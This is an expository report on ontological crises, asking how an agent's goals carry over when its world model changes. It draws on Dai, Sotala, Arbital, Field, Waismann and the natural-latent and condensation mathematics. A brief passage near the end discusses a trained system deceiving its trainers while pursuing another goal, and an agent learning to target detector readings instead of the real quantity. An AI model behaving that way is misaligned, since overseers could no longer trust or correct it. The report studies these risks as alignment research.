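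Finally, Dai suggests that there may be no principled translation. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would reject a translation that seemed arbitrary. But evolution put human world models together piecemeal, so perhaps no translation is principled enough to satisfy them. If other approaches to moral philosophy also failed, people might be no better off than the robot, and Dai thinks nihilism would then be a legitimate response. He presents this only as a possibility, and also hopes that one general algorithm might resolve many such problems at once.

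### Too many translations or none

One reader argued that values never lose their meaning. A person's senses and brain turn the state of the world, $w$, into a mental model through a process $f$, and a second process, $v$, turns that model into a value judgement. The result, $v(f(w))$, is a judgement about the world, whatever physics best describes $w$. New physics only improves people's description of $f$. The discomfort comes later, when they can examine in more detail how they judge and find things they want to change.

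This has the same form as de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$, but $f$ is a physical process instead of a map chosen to make two models agree. Dai could not see what $f$ might be, since it has to accept any possible state of the world. His doubt seems justified, because a human brain produces a mental model only in worlds that contain that brain, so $f$ doesn't cover a future in which all minds have merged. Where $f$ does apply, it includes the brain's mistakes. The perfect replica from the previous section produces the same mental model as the diamond, so $v(f(w))$ is the same for both, even if the person wants the real one. The reply shows that a change of physics doesn't turn old values into nonsense, but it gives little help with copied and merged minds.

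Another reader thought that the problem has too many solutions rather than none. If the robot only has to keep collecting change in an ordinary house, many utility functions over particles will do, though they may assign different values to a half-melted coin or a coin from a country that no longer exists. Further requirements would reduce the number, but the reader saw no reason to expect it to fall suddenly to zero unless people insisted that their translated morality be the only possible one. Yet people who dislike arbitrariness may insist on something close to that. Ten acceptable translations would still leave them in a crisis if they needed a reason to prefer one and would not choose at random.

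A third reader argued that a component of the ontology that isn't real is much harder to deal with than one that merely isn't fundamental. If everything real reduces to physical facts and logic, a utility function that refers only to real things must have some formulation in fundamental terms, however long. This presumably holds for goals about coins, and perhaps for goals about pain, but a goal that refers to a god who doesn't exist may have no such formulation. On this argument, Dai's pessimism applies to only part of human values, although a formulation that exists may still be impossible to find.

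Others saw no crisis. One remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them any harder to eat, and another didn't find applying morality a daily struggle. However, people already disagree about when a fetus or baby becomes able to feel pain, and about which animals can. They can't settle these questions with an everyday model that attaches pain to people.

### Values as learned concepts

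*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) comes closest to describing a cognitive algorithm. Sotala's theory starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The value of a situation is the future reward the agent can expect from it, and to learn efficiently the agent must treat situations with similar expected rewards as similar. Sotala suggests that human concepts group situations in this way. In his theory, a human value is a concept that covers situations in which a person has previously received rewards, and that the person now values for its own sake. The brain may record the concept's value as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to it.

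Such feelings can extend to situations nobody has met before. People feel sad, for instance, because they judge that they have lost something valuable, whatever it is. Sotala quotes two psychologists who expect that if people learn to clone themselves, a man who wants this ability and believes he has lost it will feel sad.

If this is right, an ontology is partly a tool for obtaining rewards, and a person whose ontology fails can build another around the same rewards. In a later version of the idea, the deepest values are feelings, such as being loved or being safe, which the brain computes from patterns in experience. A new theory of physics doesn't change these patterns, which would explain why most people get through a change of world view. But this version would also make human values resemble the percept-based goals that de Blanc rejected, since a convincing deception could satisfy someone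 who wants only to feel loved.

The evidence is indirect, because neither of the results Sotala cites shows what happens to a person's values during a change of ontology. In one study, high-school students' feelings about images related to health predicted their behaviour. The other result is that DeepMind's Atari-playing system gave similar internal representations to game states of similar value, even when some looked different on the screen.

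### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* is about what people should do rather than what they do. It proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X, though other considerations may modify this.

The entry imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The thought of colliding particles gives them no warm feelings, because their emotions respond automatically only to the mind's built-in picture of the world. They might conclude that heat doesn't exist, and despair. Arbital argues that this conclusion contains a hidden value judgement that physics doesn't support, namely that only fundamental heat can matter. Moving particles do what heat does, such as melting ice and spreading their motion from hot objects to cold ones. Warm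 water is still warm, and the species can make a habit of imagining warmth whenever it thinks of particles in motion.

Arbital admits that consistency alone can't justify the rule. An agent that has erased its feelings about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values the motion of particles. A confused person who wants only to be consistent has no reason to become one rather than the other. The entry appeals instead to the intuition that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing. It also suggests asking what people would have valued if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told them to panic about it.

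The rule is less clear when a concept splits, as "carbon" did in the diamond example. If the species had used one concept of warmth for both fireplaces and chilli peppers, both would keep their value by default, but learning that they differ might reasonably change how people feel about one of them.

A different difficulty arises if the value has become attached to a false theory. Suppose the species believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. The closest thing to caloric in the new physics might be electricity, but it would be odd to start valuing that. Arbital recommends going back to the feelings that came before the theory and finding what they correspond to in the new model. How far back to go is unsettled. The belief that all sapient beings have rights is not innate, and the history that produced it may have included factual mistakes, such as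 the belief that God created all souls equal. A procedure that discarded every idea with a mistake in its history might discard the belief in rights.

### Religious belief, free will and duplicated selves

Dai doubts that loss of faith is a severe ontological crisis, because a model that contains gods, oneself, other people and matter is much closer to the same model without gods than either is to particle physics. The two models are indeed similar, but the severity also depends on how much of the person's goal involved the gods. One reader considered someone for whom God's displeasure matters more than everything else put together. The slightest difference in the probability of displeasing God outweighs any other consideration, so the person's remaining preferences almost never affect a decision. If the person stops believing in God, those preferences determine every decision, although the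 person may never have had to work them out.

In a similar example, a culture justifies almost all its values by the happiness of its ancestors, then stops believing that the ancestors still exist. Its members could keep only the values that have some other justification, keep all their values on new grounds, treat the ancestors' happiness as an abstract ideal, or change only the values that ancestor worship had distorted. Their new model of the world is consistent with all of these choices. Arbital suggests that people who believed "good" means whatever God wants go back to the feelings that came before the theory, and the same advice would apply here. But the feelings of people raised among ancestor worshippers may be inseparable from the worship.

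People may often get through a change of world view without any special procedure, because their goals rest on several reasons at once. Pärnpuu gives the example of someone who disapproves of stealing because they were once a victim, dislike dishonesty and fear punishment. If one reason disappears, the disapproval probably remains. An agent with a single explicit utility function has no such backup. Even so, the change can be hard for people. One LessWrong reader described about two weeks of depression after concluding that the universe has no meaning. The depression ended when the reader decided that people care about things because their genes and brains make them care. This is a single self-report, and others in the discussion knew of people who had fared worse.

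Free will is harder to translate because the concept has more than one role. Faced with evidence that humans are physical systems, some people reject that conclusion, some give up free will, and some redefine free will so that a physical system can have it. The redefinition is a rescue in Arbital's sense. It succeeds if the concept was meant to distinguish people who act after deliberation from people who act under threat, because that distinction still holds if humans are physical systems. But nothing in physics makes a person the ultimate origin of an act, so the rescue fails if that was the concept's purpose. People who agree on all the physics can still disagree about which role mattered.

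Duplication gives the rule two candidates for a role that only one can fill. If a machine makes an exact copy of a woman who has always saved for her own old age, two people wake up with her memories and character. She could now care about both equally, care only about the one with the original body, or divide her concern between them. All three policies are consistent with everything she did before. Imagining that she had grown up with duplication doesn't help much, because a society with copying machines could have raised her with any of these attitudes. Some Buddhists hold that a person is a stream of mental events with no unchanging self, so people can clearly revise the concept of a person and keep living by an ethical code. But that revision didn't require anyone to decide how to value copies.

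History also provides cases. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* mentions a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s as someone with strong but underdefined preferences. After Yugoslavia broke up, loyalty to Croatia conflicted with loyalty to Yugoslavia. Armstrong also lists things that mattered in Warwick's world during the Wars of the Roses, including the harvest, teaching children, feudal duty and the struggle between York and Lancaster. A Warwick transported to the present would still know what it meant to teach children, but would not find a feudal hierarchy. These examples are brief prompts in a set of slides, and turning them into test data would require detailed histories.

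### What "mass" referred to

Philosophers of science face a similar question about the words of abandoned theories. Thomas Kuhn begins *Dubbing and Redubbing* by observing that historians find passages in old scientific texts that make no sense, and have usually ignored them or attributed them to error. In an earlier passage, quoted in *Meaning spaces*, he argued that the laws physicists derive from relativity for low speeds resemble Newton's laws but are not the same laws. On his view, words such as "mass" refer to different things in the two theories.

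Hartry Field took a different position in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Relativity has two quantities that resemble Newtonian mass. Proper mass, $m_0$, is the same however fast an object moves. Relativistic mass, $m$, grows with the object's speed $v$, where $c$ is the speed of light:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Proper mass and relativistic mass each preserve something that Newtonians believed. Proper mass is the same for all observers, and relativistic mass multiplied by velocity gives momentum, but no single quantity does both. For an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newtonians had no occasion to distinguish them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that their word "mass" partially referred to both quantities and did not determinately refer to either.

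Suppose a Newtonian programmer tells an agent to increase the total mass of the blocks in a laboratory. At 60% of the speed of light, an object's relativistic mass is 1.25 times its proper mass. If "mass" means relativistic mass, spinning four one-kilogram blocks around the laboratory at that speed is as good as adding a fifth block at rest. If it means proper mass, spinning them achieves nothing. If Field is right, the agent could not determine which reading is correct even from a complete record of how Newtonians used the word. The instruction still has content, because adding a fifth block increases the total mass on both readings. Physicists today generally use "mass" for proper mass, but they adopted that convention later and did not discover that Newton meant proper mass.

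Field's conclusion depends on how words get their reference, which philosophers dispute. If a word refers to whatever fits its users' beliefs, "mass" referred to nothing, because nothing fits everything Newtonians believed about it. If a word refers to whatever caused the effects it was introduced to explain, even "caloric" referred to something, because the motion of particles caused those effects. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* discusses both difficulties and proposes a combined theory, in which a causal description can survive a change of theory if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. A rule for translating goals has to strike a similar balance. If it requires too close a match with the old concept, the agent loses its goal, and if it allows too loose a match, the agent may pursue electricity instead of warmth.

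### Cases that nobody foresaw

Friedrich Waismann's idea of open texture suggests that this kind of gap is normal. He first presented it in his 1945 article "Verifiability", according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). He argued that no set of rules can settle how to apply an empirical term in every possible situation. Margalit explains in *Open Texture* that this is because nobody can envisage all the situations. In one of Waismann's examples, an animal that seems to be a cat later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It is then unclear whether the animal is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties.

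This differs from vagueness. The word "bald" is unsettled for men people meet every day, whereas "cat" could be clear for every animal so far and still be unsettled for a new one. A goal can likewise seem precise until the ontology changes, and programmers can't remove every gap by writing a more careful definition.

In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The distinction matters for an agent that meets the gigantic animal. The agent can investigate if it doesn't know whether the animal's parents were cats, but if the word "cat" has no rule for such an animal, someone has to decide whether to call it one, as with carbon-14.

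Past usage therefore settles many cases, but not all. It determines that the robot should collect the coins in an ordinary house, and it rules out electricity as a translation of warmth. It doesn't settle the cases of relativistic mass or the copied woman's savings. People have to decide those cases, and they can have good reasons for their decision even though others with the same history might decide differently.

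People may also overrule past usage. Sotala describes how American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land to "an indefinite extent, upwards". The invention of the aeroplane raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights over their land. Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision, reasoning that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose the operator to countless trespass suits. Sotala suggests that the new limit seemed right because it cost landowners little and made air travel possible. Reaching that judgement requires knowing why people valued owning land, which a bare list of their preferences would not show.

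The traditional wording seems to cover aircraft, and an agent that had applied it faithfully would have treated every unauthorised flight over private land as trespass. That makes this a weaker example of open texture than it would be if the old concept did not address aircraft.

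## Natural abstractions: concepts that different world models can share

An agent could carry a goal from one world model to another much more easily if both models contained the concept that the goal refers to. A coin-collecting robot, for example, could adopt particle physics without trouble if every accurate model had some way of picking out coins. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many different minds modelling the same world will arrive at much the same abstractions, including many human concepts. An abstraction is a summary of one part of the world that leaves out most of the detail but still supports predictions about other parts. An astronomer can treat a star as a single point with a certain mass and still predict the orbits of its planets.

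The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims: short summaries are enough to predict how most physical systems affect things far away from them, people think in terms of these summaries, and other minds will use them too. If all three are true, a goal attached to such a concept would survive most changes of model. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), an overview of the arguments, distinguishes a "unique" version, in which humans and AIs converge on one definitive set of abstractions, from a weaker "useful" version, in which they choose from a limited set that the environment determines. The weaker version would still help with ontological crises, since an agent looking for its old concept in a new model would have a manageable list to search. Some critics reject convergence more broadly, as the title of *Abstractions are not Natural* indicates. The next section takes up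 the empirical question of how far minds converge. The mathematics addresses the narrower question of when one model is certain to be able to express a concept from another.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth was motivated by a problem about values. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as the others. If a few pictures show mass graves on the news, and the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

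The AI has confused what the person values with what the person can see. In Wentworth's terms, human values are a function of latent variables, quantities that people don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. Trees and other people's happiness are both latent variables. Someone can want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily somewhere, without ever finding out whether they are. But latent variables belong to a model, and the model may be wrong. For example, a person may want ghosts to be really happy, even though ghosts don't exist.

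An AI that tries to help may therefore make wrong predictions if it uses the person's world model, but its own model may not define the variables that the person's values depend on. This is an ontological crisis between two minds instead of within one. To solve the pointers problem, we would have to find what, if anything, each latent variable corresponds to in the world or in another model, and define "corresponds". Wentworth thinks that some latent variables clearly do correspond to something. For example, even an alien with a radically different model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree gives information about the rest.

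Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth took the problem's name, endorsed this account but argued against imposing a general method of matching models from outside. He thought people already have preferences about how to treat a concept that fails. If an AI combines a person's utility function with the belief that the moon is made of blue cheese, it will make plans that the person has good reason to distrust, even if the utility function is perfect. Demski would have the AI learn the beliefs people endorse on reflection and how they would want it to deal with things like ghosts. Wentworth replied that this made sense and made him more inclined to see a solution as a rule for deferring, which would specify when a person defers to the AI's model and how to translate between the two sets of variables. So the AI would probably need a translation even on Demski's view.

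### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such a translation is certain to exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be two regions of space or one region at two times. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable $\Lambda^A$, and Bob's with a latent variable $\Lambda^B$, which may be completely different. The models give the same probabilities for the observables, an assumption called agreement on observables:

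$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B]$$

Each latent must also account for all the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$. This condition is called mediation:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

For example, an observer can use some rolls of a biased die to predict others, but only because those rolls are evidence about the bias. Once the observer knows the bias, the rolls are independent.

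Alice wants to be sure that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever latent Bob uses. If $\Lambda^A = g(\Lambda^B)$, her utility function $U(\Lambda^A)$ becomes $U(g(\Lambda^B))$ in his model. The function $g$ serves the same purpose as de Blanc's map, but Alice would know before seeing Bob's model that $g$ exists.

For this she needs a second condition, redundancy, which requires that each observable alone is enough to determine the latent:

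$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle shows the bicycle's colour, so the colour is roughly redundant across patches. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

Their first theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. To prove this in the exact case, suppose $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, so $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. For any fixed value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So $\Lambda'$ is constant for each value of $\Lambda$, which makes it a function of $\Lambda$.

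The theorem also holds approximately. The conditional entropy $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is the average number of bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remain for someone who knows $\Lambda$. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{med}$ bits, and each observable leaves at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

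The translatability theorem follows. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so the first theorem applies. To prove the converse, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob may use $X_1$ as his latent. Once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ provides no further information about it, so $X_1$ counts as a mediator. The same is true of $X_2$. For Alice's guarantee to hold in both cases, her latent must be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition.

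The converse depends on letting Bob choose such awkward latents. It shows that only natural latents translate into every possible model, but a concept that isn't natural may still translate into all the models a sensible agent would learn. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim necessity only "absent further constraints".

The first theorem also implies that two natural latents over the same observables are functions of each other, so there is at most one, apart from relabelling. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. It can still be complex. For example, if two hard drives hold identical copies of a library, the natural latent between them is the whole library.

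### Exact and approximate cases

Two small examples, constructed for this report, show what the conditions require. In the first, each observable has two bits. The first bit is the same in both, a fair coin toss $S$, and the second bits are separate tosses, independent of $S$ and of each other. Either observable reveals $S$, and the observables are independent given $S$, so $S$ is an exact natural latent. Bob might use all of $X_1$ as his latent, whose first bit is $S$. Or he might scramble $S$ with a random bit and keep both the result and the random bit, which together let him recover $S$. An agent that wants $S$ to be 1 can keep this goal in either model.

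In the second example, $X_1$ is a fair bit and $X_2$ copies it correctly 90% of the time. All four combinations can then occur, with probabilities of 0.45 for each matching pair and 0.05 for each mismatched one. Redundancy requires $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for every combination that can occur, so $f_1(0)$, $f_1(1)$, $f_2(0)$ and $f_2(1)$ must all be equal. The latent would have to be a constant, but a constant can't explain why the bits usually match. So no exact natural latent exists. If Alice uses $X_1$ as her latent, mediation holds exactly, but someone who sees only $X_2$ is left with

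$$H(X_1 \mid X_2) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty about a latent that contains only one bit. If Bob's latent is $X_2$, his best translation of her goal refers to the wrong value one time in ten. Using a constant instead removes the redundancy error but leaves a mediation error of 0.53 bits, which is all the information the two bits share.

Larger observations can solve this problem. Suppose each observable contains nine independent readings of a hidden fair bit, and each reading is correct 90% of the time. The majority of the nine readings is wrong less than once in a thousand times. The hidden bit then mediates exactly, with a redundancy error of at most about 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate, and they recommend grouping data in this way. For a thousand rolls of a biased die, they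 would treat the first 500 as one observable and the rest as another, because their error bound grows with the number of observables.

Their worked example uses a coin whose unknown bias is initially equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, notes the median result, which is whichever side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is nearly redundant because the second batch usually has the same median. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. According to the theorem, the bias therefore determines that median to within $2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. A more careful calculation reduces this to 0.058 bits, since the first batch determines its own median exactly.

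Nearly all of the error comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips show the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so roughly 6% of the possible biases are too close to ½ to tell which side they fall on. For these coins the median contributes almost a full bit of error, which makes the average over all coins about 0.06 bits. That average is reassuring if the coin is drawn at random, but an agent that could choose the coin, and gained from a mismatch between the batches, would look for nearly fair ones, where the translation is close to useless. The theorem limits the error only under the model's own probabilities, and an agent that pursues a goal changes which situations occur.

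The temperature of a gas, which is also the quantity in de Blanc's goal, is a more practical example. If a gas is in equilibrium in a closed container, its temperature can be estimated precisely from any moderately large chunk, so temperature is approximately redundant. Molecular collisions are chaotic and quickly erase other information, so the detailed states of well-separated chunks are approximately independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect the natural latent to be roughly the temperature, though their argument is intuitive and doesn't include a calculation. Strictly, the latent would have to be a rounded temperature, because no finite chunk determines every decimal place. The example also depends on equilibrium, because if an agent heats one side of a room, no single temperature describes both sides.

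### What the two models must agree on

The guarantee requires both models to predict the chosen observables equally well, but scientists usually replace a theory because it predicts something wrongly. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the models may disagree about everything else. A scientist can choose two parts of the world that the old theory describes correctly, find a natural latent over them, and expect it to carry over to any later theory that explains how those parts are related. They have in mind the way general relativity has to reproduce Newtonian gravity under ordinary conditions. Small disagreements over the chosen observables may not matter much either, because a lemma in their appendix shows that if one distribution satisfies a condition such as mediation, another distribution close to it nearly does.

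The theorem would give only limited help to the Newtonian programmer who wants more mass in the laboratory. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two sets of weighings of the same slow-moving block. Relativity predicts practically the same readings, so a relativistic model that explains them must determine the block's mass about as precisely as the scales do. But proper mass and relativistic mass both fit these readings. At speeds where the two differ noticeably, Newtonian predictions are wrong and the theorem no longer applies, so the programmer still has to choose between the two kinds of mass.

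It is also unclear what the observables should be. In the gas example they are the detailed states of chunks of gas, which nobody observes. In a classical model those states are the positions and velocities of atoms, which de Blanc's agent loses when it learns quantum physics. The old and new models can't give the same probabilities for quantities that only one of them contains.

If the observables are sensor readings instead, both models contain them. But redundancy then makes the latent a function of those readings, so it can't distinguish a diamond from a perfect replica, or a happy person from one with a fixed grin. This was the objection to goals stated in terms of percepts, and it is part of why the pointers problem is hard. The most promising observables are somewhere in between, perhaps facts that both models can describe and that don't depend on any particular sensor, such as what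 a thermometer would read if placed in a given corner of the room. But then someone has to check that the new model still describes them. Demski (2025) makes the related point in *Condensation* that dividing observations into variables already puts a conceptual frame on them.

The choice of observables can even settle a question of value. Suppose the observables are two halves of a diamond in which carbon-14 is evenly mixed. If they include only how the atoms bond, isotopes make almost no difference and carbon-14 counts as carbon. If they also include weight, either half is enough to determine the proportion of carbon-14, so the natural latent includes that proportion. The diamond-making agent's designers would still have to decide which observables matter.

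### Which human values depend on natural latents

Many things that people value may not be natural latents. Wellbeing, for instance, seems to combine health, friendship, freedom from pain and other things. A person's medical records contain little information about their friendships, and their letters may contain little about their health. Neither source alone is enough to determine their wellbeing, so wellbeing fails the redundancy condition for this pair of observables.

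This matters less if the parts of wellbeing are natural latents over other observables. A function of translatable variables is itself translatable, so the agent could translate each part and combine them as before. Wentworth draws the same distinction in a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. His personal estimate is at least 85% that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He is less certain that the values themselves are, mainly because they vary so much between cultures.

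Cultures also differ in their concepts. A people who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but Wentworth expects them to recognise it immediately as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere snowy. Navigators in different cultures may have chosen different concepts, depending on their tools and aims, from a set that the environment determines. These replies are plausible, but they make the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can always attribute a failure to converge to differences in the two minds' data. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to specify in advance how similar two minds' data must be for their concepts to match.

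Natural latents also leave open some of the choices from the previous section. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a system in which one component stays the same over time while everything else gets scrambled, and they expect that component to be a natural latent between the early and late states. A person's memories and character might play this role from one year to the next. But both copies of the duplicated woman would then count as continuing her, so the latent wouldn't determine whose old age she should save for.

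The broader hypothesis could still be true even if natural latents turn out to be the wrong mathematics. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) distinguish the hypothesis from what they call the redundant information hypothesis, which is one mathematical description of natural abstractions. They also criticise the research programme's progress, its relevance to alignment and its methods. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

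### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but most world models contain many concepts, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with such systems of concepts. It starts from a set of given variables, which Demski suggests thinking of as the answers to questions people might ask. Demski compares a set of concepts to reference notebooks at an information desk, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook with any of the relevant tags, and a good filing system keeps the total amount of text as small as possible. A notebook on differential equations should therefore carry the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that the notebooks on those subjects don't repeat the same material.

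Formally, let $Y_A$ be the concept that contributes to exactly the given variables in the set $A$. The cost of a set of questions $B$ is the total information in all the concepts that contribute to any of them, where each concept counts only for what it adds to the more general concepts above it:

$$\chi(B) = \sum_{A \cap B \neq \emptyset} H(Y_A \mid Y_{\supsetneq A}) \;\ge\; H(X_B)$$

The cost is always at least the information in the answers, $H(X_B)$. The condensation is perfect if the cost equals this minimum for every set of questions.

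*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then drawn independently, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. If each word is stored whole in its own file, answering a question about the first two words requires reading four bits, although the two words together contain only three bits of information, because both files include the topic. If the topic instead has its own file, tagged with all three words, and each word's file contains only the one remaining bit, the same question requires reading only three bits. Every other question also requires reading only the minimum number of bits.

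Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same given variables agree once each concept is grouped with all the more general concepts above it. The corresponding groups in the two systems are functions of each other. An approximate version covers systems that are close to perfect. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. Any natural latent gives rise to a simple condensation, with up to twice the error. Conversely, a condensation yields at least a weak natural latent, which one can recover from all but one of the variables but perhaps not from any single one.

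Condensation might therefore suit wellbeing better than a single latent would, because health and friendship could be separate concepts relevant to different questions. But a perfect condensation requires that each shared concept can be determined from any one of the variables it contributes to, so the bit that copies another with 90% reliability has no perfect condensation either. Demski notes that some data don't even have an approximate one. A simple example, again this report's own, is two independent fair bits and a third that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of these bits are independent, so no two share a concept, but any two together determine the third.

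Demski also has reservations about the theory because it ignores how much computation is needed and its retrieval rule seems artificial. It also describes a good system of concepts without providing a way to find one. Kirchner used the score to rank several methods of extracting concepts from small language models, but did not test whether two good systems agree, which is the claim that matters for ontological crises.

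Eisenstat's list of open problems, *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), shows how far the theory is from realistic world models. The theory works for a collection of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two rolls and each die contributes to many observations. The hidden biases are then nearly unique as latents, but Eisenstat calls this example artificial and asks for better ones. A random walk, in which a particle moves one step up or down at each moment, is harder. The particle's position at any moment separates its past from its future, so one modeller might describe the walk by its position at certain moments and another by its position at different ones. Eisenstat expects a few of one modeller's variables together to approximately determine each of the other's, rather than a one-to-one match. A goal attached to one variable in the old model could then become a goal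 about several in the new one, with some error.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, and is more interested in what particular agents have in common. Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't yet reflect this philosophical difference, since it also specifies conditions under which one set of latents is correct. Demski observes in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) that both theories are attempts to show that agents who agree on a few given variables will also share many abstract concepts. More importantly, neither theory explains what to do if an agent's new model lacks the given variables.

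Machine-learning researchers study the related problem of identifiability, which concerns when data determine the latent variables behind them. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that a language model's internal representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts, if the outputs are varied enough and the text so far leaves almost no uncertainty about the latent concepts. The second condition resembles redundancy but is weaker, because only the text as a whole has to reveal the concepts, not each part separately. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) study identifiability together with extrapolation, which concerns how the latent structure that data reveal determines what to expect in unseen conditions. This is closer to an ontological crisis, though these models concern prediction and not goals.

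### Having a concept and pursuing it

Even if every accurate model can express human wellbeing, an agent with such a model need not care about it. The translatability theorem shows that a function $g$ from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but not how to find it. Bob's model may not represent Alice's concept separately. In the two-bit example, if he uses the whole of $X_1$ as his latent, that latent contains $S$, but the theorem does not imply that he treats $S$ as a distinct concept. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that real minds often would represent such concepts separately. A system with limited capacity for passing information between its parts should favour the smallest mediator, and a system with unreliable inputs should track what many inputs have in common. Both considerations favour the natural latent. But they acknowledge that communicating agents would still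 face the hard task of working out which words refer to which latents.

After that, someone has to attach the agent's goal to the right concept. *Convergence of abstractions*, in which a research group explains its interest in the subject, describes a two-part plan. The first part is to train a system whose world model represents human values accurately enough, and the second is to build a relatively simple optimiser that targets this representation. The group considers this plan far from sufficient for building safe superintelligence, but thinks it might be a key stage in a more gradual programme. Convergence would make the first part easier, but the second is a separate problem, because an agent could represent people's wishes perfectly and use that knowledge to manipulate them.

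The 2021 overview warns that if the goal that trainers intend is a natural concept, a system can learn it more easily, and a system that understands what its trainers want is better able to deceive them while it pursues something else. One reader expected natural concepts to reduce this danger, since a concept that is easier to learn could also be easier to instill as the system's actual goal. The disagreement depends on how training connects concepts to goals, which neither natural latents nor condensation addresses. For example, the agent rewarded for keeping a gas concentration low may have accurate concepts of both the concentration and the detectors' readings. If the two always matched during training, its rewards don't determine which one it learned to pursue.

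## Evidence on whether different minds learn the same concepts

Researchers can partly test the natural abstraction hypothesis by comparing what separate neural networks have learned about the same things. A network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Inputs that the network treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. The numbers mean different things in different networks, but the distances between embeddings can be compared. If two networks both place dolphins nearer to whales than to sharks, they group animals in at least partly the same way.

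### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Under this hypothesis, pictures and texts are like the shadows, and networks trained on them are learning a model of the world that produced them.

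Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of $n$ items, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in network A, and $N_B(i)$ the $k$ closest in network B. The overlap is the average share of items that the two lists have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|$$

It is 1 if the lists always match. With 1,024 items and lists of ten, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

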